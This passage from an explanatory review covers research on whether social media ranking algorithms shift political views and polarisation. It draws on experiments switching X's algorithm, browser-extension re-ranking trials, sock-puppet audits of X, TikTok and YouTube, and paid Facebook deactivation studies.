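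Switching the ranking on or off barely changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues think party loyalties may be too rigid to change in a few weeks, although they note that feeds re-ranked by researchers have changed affective polarisation. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, said the algorithm seems to have influenced specific positions within people's existing outlooks without converting anyone to another party.

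The algorithm may nevertheless have widened the gap on policy between Democrats and everyone else, without making either party feel colder towards the other. Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats barely moved. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

### How reliable the estimate is

The switch-on result comes only from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, about 600 in each group. The gap in views on the Trump investigations, for example, amounts to about 33 people in a group of 600. With so few participants, an effect on the index smaller than about 0.085 SD would not have reached statistical significance. Small studies tend to overstate the effects they detect, so the true effect is more likely below 0.12 SD than above it. The researchers set the sample size according to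 their budget and did not calculate beforehand how many people they would need.

Only the final survey asked about policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine, so the experiment shows a difference between groups but not how any individual's views changed. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, that difference is good evidence of an effect. Combining the answers into an index also reduces the risk of singling out a chance result on one question.

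About 22% of the people who took the first survey did not complete the last one. This dropout rate was nearly the same for the two assigned feeds, though slightly higher among people who had to switch. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far selective dropout could have biased the estimates and concluded that it did not explain the findings.

The evidence that people used their assigned feed is mostly self-reported. In the final survey, 85% said they had stuck to it always or most of the time. Among those who let the researchers check through a browser extension, 89% were on the right feed. People who went back to their old feed without reporting it would make the two groups more alike, which would normally hide an effect rather than create one. This could in principle have hidden an effect of switching the ranking off, but with compliance near 85% it could hardly have hidden one as large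 as 0.12 SD.

Self-selection is a harder problem, because the chronological users had chosen not to use X's default feed. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. This limits whom the switch-on estimate describes, but does not bias it, because the researchers randomly chose which of these users to move to the ranked feed. Self-selection is also another possible explanation for the asymmetry, since the people whom the researchers switched on may have been more impressionable than those they switched off.

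Gauthier and colleagues tested this by reweighting each group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits, and the asymmetry remained. They also found that ranked-feed users whose measured traits resembled those of the typical chronological-feed user did not respond like one. Neither test accounts for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. Someone who chooses a chronological feed to control what they see may react differently when a company starts choosing for them.

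The participants were not new to X, although Gauthier and colleagues describe their finding as an effect of "initial exposure" to the algorithm. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and many participants had probably used it before opting out. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that the study does not show how the algorithm would affect someone new to the platform.

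### How followed accounts can outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. To compare the two feeds, they paid participants to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each. A language model, Llama 3, classified the posts, and human annotators checked the classifications.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
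| --- | --- | --- |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, as expected in a sample with twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The ranked feed was only somewhat more conservative than the chronological one, but its share of news was less than half as large. Díaz Catalán argued that when the algorithm suppresses traditional media, more radical voices take their place. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing more conservative posts from that of seeing less news.

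The experiment also cannot show why the feed favoured conservative posts. The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes highly engaging posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. On this view, the political shift was a by-product of ranking by engagement. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner. Their data are compatible with both explanations.

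Among the 556 participants who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed, those who switched to the ranked feed were then more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 SD. They did not follow significantly more or fewer liberal accounts or news outlets.

These follows changed what participants would see even without the algorithm. The extension recorded both feeds, whichever one a participant was using, so the researchers could examine the chronological feeds of people who had just spent seven weeks on the ranked one. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

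A few new follows can change a chronological feed a lot, because it shows more from accounts that post often. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, then adds five activists who each post ten times a day. The activists are about 5% of the accounts but supply a third of the posts. If the user later turns the ranking off, X stops suggesting new activists, but posts from those five keep appearing. In the anchored model of the previous section, opinions drift back once the push stops, but a followed account can keep pushing for as long as the user follows it.

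This account fits the finding that people who switched the algorithm off did not noticeably change whom they followed and did not change their opinions. It also fits the percentages from the final survey, where everyone who had recently used the ranked feed gave similar answers and only those who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently.

But the follows were not randomly assigned, so the experiment does not show that they caused the change in opinion. People whose views had shifted for some other reason might then have followed more conservative activists. The researchers also inferred that the effect lasts by comparing two different groups of people, rather than by turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. A direct test would return users whose algorithm had been switched on to their chronological feeds and survey them again several months later, ideally after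 asking a random half to unfollow the accounts they had started following while it was on.

The same percentages suggest that the effect levels off fairly quickly. Costa, in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article from one of the researchers' universities, asks what might happen over a few years if seven weeks can shift opinions. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, former chronological users gave about the same answers as people who had been using it all along. If the long-standing users had drifted steadily for years, they should have been well to the right of the newcomers. This is weak evidence, however, because the two groups differed from the start.

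### Whether this explains Meta's results

The accounts people already followed could explain why Meta's chronological feed had no effect on attitudes. Everyone in that experiment had been using a ranked feed, and the chronological feed still drew on friends, pages and groups they had chosen while using the ranked one. People on X who switched the algorithm off were in a similar position, and switching had no effect on their attitudes either.

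This explanation should apply less to Facebook, though. X's ranked feed shows many posts from strangers, which is how users find new activists to follow. Nyhan and colleagues describe social media feeds as typically limited to accounts that users already follow, and on Facebook many of those accounts belong to friends they know from elsewhere. Reshared posts may have introduced Facebook users to new pages, but less directly than X's feed introduced users to new accounts.

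Follows accumulated over years are a poor explanation of the result on like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues demoted posts from the friends, pages and groups that are supposed to carry the algorithm's influence forward, and attitudes still did not change. If those follows had been sustaining people's polarisation, cutting like-minded posts by a third should have had at least some effect. The 92 a day that remained may have been enough to sustain it, however, especially since participants reacted to each of them at a higher rate than before. The researchers also found no sign that the effect varied with how long someone had been on Facebook.

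Differences in measurement probably account for part of the contrast. Nyhan and colleagues scored issue positions by how well they matched the person's own political side. If a feed moved everybody to the right, conservatives would score as more consistent and liberals as less so, and the two changes would tend to cancel out. The other Meta experiments also reported mainly on polarisation and knowledge. On X, switching on the algorithm changed opinions on particular issues, scored from liberal to conservative, but not affective polarisation. A study of X that used the Meta measures might well have reported no effect.

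Facebook's ranking may also have had no consistent slant. The best way to find out would be to repeat the X experiment there, switching the algorithm on for people who already use Facebook's chronological option. Gauthier and colleagues call for more evidence of this kind from other platforms. Until someone does this, Meta's null results are good evidence that changing a feed for three months does not reduce polarisation among existing users, but much weaker evidence that Facebook's ranking had not already influenced those users.

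### One platform in one summer

The X result describes one version of one algorithm. The experiment took place after Musk had bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has changed its ranking many times since. Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that one-off field experiments on online behaviour quickly lose their value because the platforms keep changing. This seems right about the direction and size of the effect, which depend on what the feed promotes. The finding that people keep following accounts they found through a recommender will probably hold for longer, since it depends more on users' habits than on particular ranking weights.

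Outside experts were similarly cautious about other countries. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism at the University of Navarra, praised the study's rigour but said a conservative shift elsewhere was only a hypothesis. Quattrociocchi said ranking by engagement could favour other political orientations in countries where the supply of popular content is different. The effect is also likely to be smaller for occasional users, whom the experiment excluded. Laspra cited an estimate that 21% of American adults use X, and added that journalists and politicians pass on what they see there to people who don't use it.

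When researchers switch one person's feed, everyone else keeps writing for the old ranking. In the Meta studies, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2025 study of Twitter, notes that ranking may also influence attitudes indirectly, by rewarding some kinds of post and so changing what people write. Both groups in an experiment read the resulting posts, so comparing the groups cannot measure that part of the effect.

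## Experiments that change what the ranking rewards

Americans feel slightly less hostile towards the other party when their feeds contain fewer hostile political posts. The change is about two degrees on a 100-degree feeling thermometer. The experiments on X and Meta's platforms replaced or broadly altered the feed, whereas the trials that found this effect changed the ranking of particular kinds of post. These researchers used browser extensions that rearrange a feed before it appears on screen, so they did not need the platforms' permission.

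### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day trial with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

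The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to the feeds of others. Each of these two groups had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
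| Warmth towards the other party, day after the trial (95% confidence interval) | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Both intervals for the day after the trial come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly. About 74% of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so few probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the final survey.

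The thermometer results cover only feelings towards the other party, which is half of affective polarisation as usually measured. A 23% increase in hostile posts also had about as large an effect as a 91% cut, which is odd. The intervals are wide, so the true effects may differ in size. The inserted posts also matched the participant's political side, so they may have been more persuasive than the average hostile post.

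Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in likes, reposts or time on X. But participants shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in their control group. The trial was too small to rule out a real drop of that size, which would matter to a company.

### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this approach so far. The researchers chose three rankers through a competition and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to a control group or to one of the five rankers, which altered participants' Facebook, X and Reddit feeds through a browser extension from September 2024 to February 2025.

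In the table, "polarisation" combines the thermometer gap between the parties with how comfortable people are having friends in each. "Experience" covers whether users had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something harmful. Asterisks mark results with a p-value below 0.05.

| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
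| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raises compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Does the same and lowers insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Swaps political posts for ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Swaps political posts for ones both parties should value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
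| Adds news from 95 reliable outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* |

Stray and colleagues specified ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed: polarisation, experience and active time. They found no significant effect on news knowledge, even from the ranker that added news, or on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it.

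The combined effect on polarisation is small and uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to −0.003 SD, and the p-value of about 0.02 would not be significant after a strict correction for testing ten outcomes. The thermometer gap shrank by 1.48 degrees, which is not quite significant on its own, and about half of that reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. However, all five estimates are in the same direction, which would be unlikely if none of the rankers worked. The differences between the rankers are too small to say which was best.

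The evidence that the rankers made the platforms less pleasant or useful is stronger (p < 0.01). Most of that effect came from the rankers that added news or stereotype-defying posts. Stray and colleagues explain the effect by suggesting that negative news is upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that inserted posts from strangers may have displaced posts users valued.

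Time on Reddit also fell, by 0.20 minutes a day. The increase on X is surprising, because a company that already maximises engagement should lose some when outsiders change its ranking. But the increase of 0.32 minutes probably describes the first two rankers better than all five. The combined figures for active time are almost identical to those for the first two alone, and a simple average of all five would give an increase on X of only about 0.13 minutes.

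### Ranking by what users say they want

These trials show that hostile posts can worsen feelings, but they don't show that engagement ranking makes such posts more common. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* tested this on Twitter in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets from both the ranked and the chronological feed of each of 806 users, mixed them and asked the users to rate each one.

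Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) than those in the chronological feed, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Readers slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they wanted to see its political tweets less than the chronological feed's (0.18 SD). These are immediate reactions to single tweets, so they are not evidence of lasting change.

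The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, putting first the ones each user wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked feed, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The new feed did not significantly improve users' feelings about either side compared with the engagement-ranked feed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without making the feed more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them already picked for engagement. A platform could choose from thousands of posts, so its results might be better or worse.

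Newer data from X also suggest that engagement is a poor guide to what people value. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users in 2024 how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition and caring for others, and compared each user's answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from followed accounts tended to match the user's values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm favoured when choosing among those posts correlated at −0.15 with the user's own.

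Replies may explain part of the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. Since X weights predicted replies heavily, arguing with a post could bring a user more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues had engagement data from only 149 people for this analysis, and they say an experiment still needs to test the proposed feedback loop.

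Another way to learn what users want is to let them adjust the ranking themselves. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, built a news recommender that scored each article as

$$s = \lambda s_r + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\text{Sim}(u_t, a_t) + \text{Sim}(u_s, a_s)}{2}$$

Here $s_r$ is the predicted chance that the user will vote for the article. The other terms measure how well the article's topic and political stance ($a_t$ and $a_s$) match the user's interests and stance ($u_t$ and $u_s$), and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts. In late 2021, half of 102 American participants could see the system's estimates of their interests and stance, and could change them with sliders. The rest could only vote articles up or down.

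People with sliders who began with extreme articles were more likely than people without sliders to move towards milder ones. Those who began with milder articles were somewhat more likely to move towards extreme ones. The range of political views recommended shrank in both groups. The sliders made people more aware that their news was one-sided, but this awareness did not reliably lead them to diversify it. The study is small and measured what the system recommended, not what users came to believe.

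### Slanted video recommendations

A more one-sided feed does not necessarily change minds, at least within half an hour. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a first video on gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. The slanted system offered three recommendations on the same side as the video just watched, while the balanced system offered two.

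The slanted system changed which videos people chose and how long they spent on the site, but it had little or no effect on their policy views, their feelings about the parties or their trust in the media. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory by assigning people to sequences of videos that became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and it also found no substantial effect on attitudes.

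The first video did influence moderates, so the surveys could detect persuasion. However, the systems differed only modestly, with one offering three like-minded options and the other two, for 15 to 30 minutes. Liu, Hu and colleagues say their results cast doubt on claims that YouTube radicalises its users en masse, but do not rule out effects of long-term use or effects on a small, susceptible minority.

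### Why targeted re-ranking can work when a switch does not

Switching off an algorithm changes many things at once, and the effects of those changes may cancel out. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, had less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues call the impact of such a switch "more diffuse" than that of re-ranking the posts thought to cause the harm.

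Their extension also removed more of the relevant content. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 11%, or roughly 17, were hostile. A 91% cut leaves one or two. People in the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources lost only three or four like-minded political posts a day, and many of those were probably civil. The YouTube-style experiments changed which side the videos took rather than how hostile they were.

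The same reasoning could explain why switching X's algorithm on or off barely changed affective polarisation, even though engagement ranking on Twitter favoured hostile tweets. The chronological feed still contained hostile posts from accounts people followed, so switching feeds probably changed people's exposure to such posts much less than the extension did.

Some of the apparent conflict also comes from limited precision. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more, while the five rankers reduced polarisation by 0.027 SD. The Facebook experiment could easily have missed an effect that small.

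Re-ranking has mainly affected feelings about the parties, and neither extension trial reported effects on policy views. Switching on X's algorithm, however, did affect views on policy. A feed could therefore become less hostile and still shift public opinion to the left or right.

### From weeks to years

Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of their effect to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. The comparison doesn't show how long the effect lasts. In Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, says the effects might fade or compound over time.

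The longer trial makes rapid compounding unlikely. A gain of 2.11 degrees a week would have exceeded 30 degrees after three and a half months, but Stray and colleagues found a change of about 1.5 degrees after a similar period. The comparison is rough because the rankers and measures differed, and it cannot rule out slow drift. Stray and colleagues argue that their estimate should reflect the long-run effect because users adjust to a new ranking within about three months. But their analysis averages the pre-election and January surveys, so it does not show whether the effect grew or faded between them. Neither trial surveyed people again weeks after their normal feed had returned, so neither shows whether their feelings went back to where they started.

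The extensions worked only in desktop browsers, but most social media use happens on phones. In the longer trial, participants averaged about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the browser. They still saw the usual ranking on their phones, which probably made the measured effects smaller than a platform-wide change would produce.

The volunteers were also unusual. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people to find their 9,386 participants, and only 3,739 completed the January survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably did not bias the comparison. But people who keep a research extension installed for months may not respond like everyone else. Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened, so their estimate probably overstates the effect on the average X user.

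Like the on/off experiments, these trials could not change what other people post. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a stronger effect, because politicians and journalists might write differently and less hostile users might share fewer hostile posts. That is plausible, but to test it, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole communities and follow them for years.

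## Audits, account deactivation and long-run trends

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one, and they were still there in 2020. This could have tested how a ranked feed affects opinion over several years, but the resulting study measured only what users saw.

Other evidence that covers more than a few weeks, or more than one feed setting, also has gaps. Audits show that ranking often changes which politics people see, but the direction varies by platform. Deactivation experiments, in which researchers pay people to leave a platform, test the effect of the whole platform, not just its ranking. Surveys show that Americans were growing more hostile to the other party decades before feeds existed, and that such hostility has fallen in several countries where social media also spread. Ranked feeds are therefore unlikely to be the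 main cause of polarisation, but they may have added to it.

### Political amplification at Twitter

Every audit needs a baseline, because a feed can only be slanted relative to some other feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues used Twitter's chronological group, which had nearly two million daily users, and compared it with a random sample of other accounts. For any set of tweets, they calculated

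$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users who saw any of them}}{\text{share of chronological-feed users who saw any of them}} - 1$$

Between April and August 2020, the ranked feed increased the reach of tweets by Canada's Liberal legislators by 43% and that of tweets by Conservative legislators by 167%. In the United Kingdom, the increases were 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left in six of the seven countries studied. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

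Among individual politicians, however, amplification had no significant association with party. The two results are compatible because a party's reach counts each user only once. Suppose two politicians from one party each reach 100 people on the chronological feed and 150 on the ranked feed, an amplification of 50% each. If no user sees both politicians, the party's reach rises from 200 to 300, so its amplification is also 50%. If 60 people see both on the ranked feed only, the party reaches 240 people there, and its amplification is 20%. The right's advantage may therefore mean that ranking spread its tweets over a wider audience, without favouring the typical conservative politician.

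Huszár and colleagues found that ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country. The results for American news depended partly on which organisation's ratings of media bias were used. Under one set of ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets gained slightly more than left-wing ones. Under the other, the clearest difference was that strongly left-wing outlets gained less than the rest. The two organisations disagree most about which outlets count as left-wing.

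The comparison probably understates the effect of ranking, because people on the chronological feed still saw posts that ranked-feed users had shared. Twitter also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed kept changing during the experiment.

### Dummy accounts on X and TikTok

Researchers outside a company usually cannot assign its users to different feeds. Many instead create automated accounts, known as sock puppets, whose behaviour they control. These accounts show what the system would offer a person who behaved in exactly the same way. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) used this method for the 2022 US midterm elections.

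For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 sock-puppet accounts on X for six weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. A quarter followed left-leaning news outlets and Democratic politicians, a quarter their right-leaning counterparts, a quarter a balanced mix, and a quarter nobody. The researchers collected 9.79 million tweets and examined those from accounts that the sock puppets did not follow. These tweets made up between 56% and 62% of the feed for sock puppets that followed someone.

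To measure amplification, Ye and colleagues counted how often each author appeared per 1,000 tweets, giving more weight to tweets near the top. They then compared partisan accounts with balanced ones:

$$a = \frac{E_{\text{partisan}} + 1}{E_{\text{balanced}} + 1} - 1$$

The amplification measure adds one to each author's rate per 1,000 tweets before comparing accounts, which stops very rare authors from producing enormous percentages. An author who appears twice per 1,000 tweets for left-leaning accounts and once for balanced ones therefore has an amplification of 50%. Among the 50 authors recommended most to each side, those whom X amplified gained an average of 37% on the left and 30% on the right. Most of them were on the account's own side, and X showed opposing voices less. This happened even though the accounts followed only about 14 media outlets, politicians and party groups, and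 never clicked, liked or replied.

In the accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure that went to the 20 most recommended authors, and left-leaning authors received 13%. The gap was smaller among the top 100, at 31% against 21%. These accounts approximate a new user on the first day, before X has any follows or clicks to base recommendations on. Ye and colleagues had to choose some interests for each account at sign-up and did so at random, but they acknowledge that these choices, trending topics and X's default settings could have affected the results.

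The direction matches that of the feeds Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X a year earlier. But an audit of this kind cannot separate a preference built into the ranking from the popularity of right-leaning accounts on X at the time. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, draws a related distinction by presenting its results as a description of what users experience, not as the effect of the algorithm over and above users' preferences.

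TikTok leaves less to the user, since its "For You" feed plays one recommended video after another. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) created 21 new accounts every week from the end of April to early November 2024. To TikTok, the accounts appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On their first day, nine accounts watched up to 400 videos favourable to Democrats, nine watched up to 400 favourable to Republicans, and three watched none. For the next six days, all 21 watched what TikTok recommended.

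*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, published in *Nature* in 2026, reported that Republican-trained accounts received about 11.8% more videos that matched their side than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposite side. The pattern appeared in all three states studied and came mainly from videos attacking a party. It remained after the researchers accounted for each video's likes, views, shares and comments, and for its creator's follower count.

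Popularity in these public counts therefore does not explain the gap, but TikTok also has data that outsiders lack, such as how long similar users watched each video. The training may also have affected the two sets of accounts unequally. In the pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched many partisan videos did not then receive meaningfully personalised political recommendations. If TikTok recognised an interest in Republican videos more easily than one in Democratic videos, the Democratic-trained accounts would have stayed closer to a generic feed, which alone could have given them fewer matching videos and more opposing ones.

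The slant also differs between platforms. Ibrahim and colleagues note in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that their earlier audit found YouTube's political recommendations leaned left in the United States. Ranking by engagement thus has no fixed political direction. The slant seems to depend on the platform's content, users and ranking details.

### Separating YouTube's pull from the viewer's choices

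A dummy account that automatically follows recommendations may end up watching extreme videos, but a real person with the same viewing history might have found even more extreme ones without any recommendations. Records of real viewing are also limited, because they show what people watched but not what YouTube offered them.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two. From the browsing records of a large US panel, they selected the viewing histories of 125 "focal users", 32 of them centrist and 93 with heavy far-right viewing. Four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others took the top recommendation in the sidebar,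 a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined the user's preference as

$$\text{preference} = \text{partisanship of the real path} - \text{partisanship of the recommended path}$$

A positive value means the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. The value was positive for all three kinds of recommendation and highest for the most partisan viewers. For the top sidebar recommendation, each far-right video among the first 60 raised the value by about 0.003, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. Thirty such videos would raise it by about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation.

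The researchers also had accounts with a far-right history switch to moderate videos. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right content after about 30 moderate videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared on the homepage after 90. This suggests that YouTube mostly stops recommending far-right videos to viewers who lose interest in them and watch moderate ones instead.

These results apply to YouTube on desktop computers after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm to recommend less borderline content. The accounts also went through months of viewing in two or three days. A deeper limitation is that the real person's 120 videos came from someone who had probably used YouTube's recommendations for years. If those recommendations had slowly changed the person's tastes, as in the feedback models described earlier, the method would count the change as the person's own preference. The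 study is strong evidence against an immediate pull towards extremes, but much weaker evidence about slow drift.

### Why exposure is a poor guide to belief

None of these audits measured opinions, and a larger change in exposure need not produce a larger change in belief. X's ranked feed was only somewhat more conservative than its chronological one, yet switching people to it shifted their views on policy. Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded posts on Facebook by about a third without detectably changing attitudes. The posts that change people's views may be a small share of what they see, or people may already have heard most of it.

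An audit can still rule out some explanations. If a feed does not show people more extreme content than they would otherwise see, its ranking cannot be radicalising them through extra exposure to extremism. Audits also help predict the direction of any effect.

### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Deactivation experiments measure beliefs and remove the platform entirely. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans $102 to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. A much larger team, including some of the same researchers, ran a similar experiment before the 2020 presidential election as part of the Meta collaboration. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues offered one group $150 to stay away for six weeks and a comparison group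 $25 to stay away for one week.

Ašimović, Nagler and colleagues (2021) studied Facebook use in Bosnia and Herzegovina during the week around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide (*Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*). Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) paid French voters €80 to leave Facebook during the 2022 presidential election (*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*).

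| Experiment | People randomised | Time away | Effect of leaving on polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2018 (Facebook) | 2,897 | 4 weeks | Issue: −0.10 SD; affective: −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| United States, 2020 (Facebook) | 19,857 | 6 weeks, against 1 | Affective: −0.031 SD (not significant); issue: none beyond ±0.04 SD |
| United States, 2020 (Instagram) | 15,585 | 6 weeks, against 1 | Affective: −0.030 SD (not significant); issue: none beyond ±0.04 SD |
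| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 (Facebook) | 556 | 1 week | Lower regard for other ethnic groups |
| France, 2022 (Facebook) | 2,246 | About 3 weeks | No overall effect, political or social |

The two American studies had different results on issue polarisation. Allcott and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because people get so much politics from other sources during a presidential campaign, or because the 2020 survey happened to cover issues that Facebook influenced less. The earlier study was also much smaller, so it may have overestimated the effect.

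Neither of the 2020 estimates for affective polarisation is statistically significant after correction for testing several outcomes. A reduction of 0.03 SD would be small but consistent with the re-ranking trials, which also found small reductions. It would equal about a year and a half of the growth in American affective polarisation, which has averaged 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite.

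As in the experiment on X, measures of polarisation may have missed a shift in one direction. Leaving Facebook made strong Democrats more consistent with their party on the issues and strong Republicans slightly less so, though the result for Republicans was not significant. The researchers suggest that both groups may have moved towards Democratic positions. Leaving Facebook also appeared to reduce Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote by 1.16 percentage points within the sample. That would matter in a close election, but the estimate did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People's ratings of Trump barely changed, which suggests the true effect on votes is smaller.

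The clearest effects of leaving Facebook were on political participation and news knowledge. People who left took part in politics less (by 0.167 SD), mostly because they posted less and signed fewer online petitions. They also knew less about recent news (by 0.098 SD). They may have become better at recognising false stories, but that estimate was not significant after correction.

People who left Facebook still used other ranked feeds. Those who let the researchers track their phones spent about eight more minutes a day on other social apps and two more on Instagram than the comparison group, which spent 43 minutes a day on Facebook. The volunteers were also unusual, as only about one in 530 of the people Meta invited ended up in the main Facebook sample. Like the feed experiments, this one cannot show what would happen if everyone changed at once.

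Five extra weeks away is also a short time for people who may have had accounts for a decade. Allcott and colleagues conclude that any contribution by Facebook to polarisation is either small or builds up over a longer period. Effects that built up over years might not reverse in five weeks, just as X users' opinions did not revert when researchers switched the ranking off.

### Different results in Bosnia, Cyprus and France

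In Bosnia, leaving Facebook worsened attitudes towards other ethnic groups, mainly among people whose offline contacts largely belonged to their own group. Arceneaux and colleagues suggest this may be because people who stayed on Facebook saw members of other groups express contrition about the genocide, while those who left talked about it mostly with their own group. In NYU CSMaP's *How do social media influence ethnic polarization*, Ašimović said that leaving social media is not a solution where offline life offers little positive contact between groups.

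Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker (2023), in *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting*, repeated the design in Cyprus and found no detectable overall effect. But among the participants they recruited in 2021, the result again depended on how mixed people's offline networks were. The study weakens confidence in the average effect found in Bosnia, but gives some support to the idea that a platform's effect depends on what replaces it, since a person with varied friends who leaves Facebook may still meet other views.

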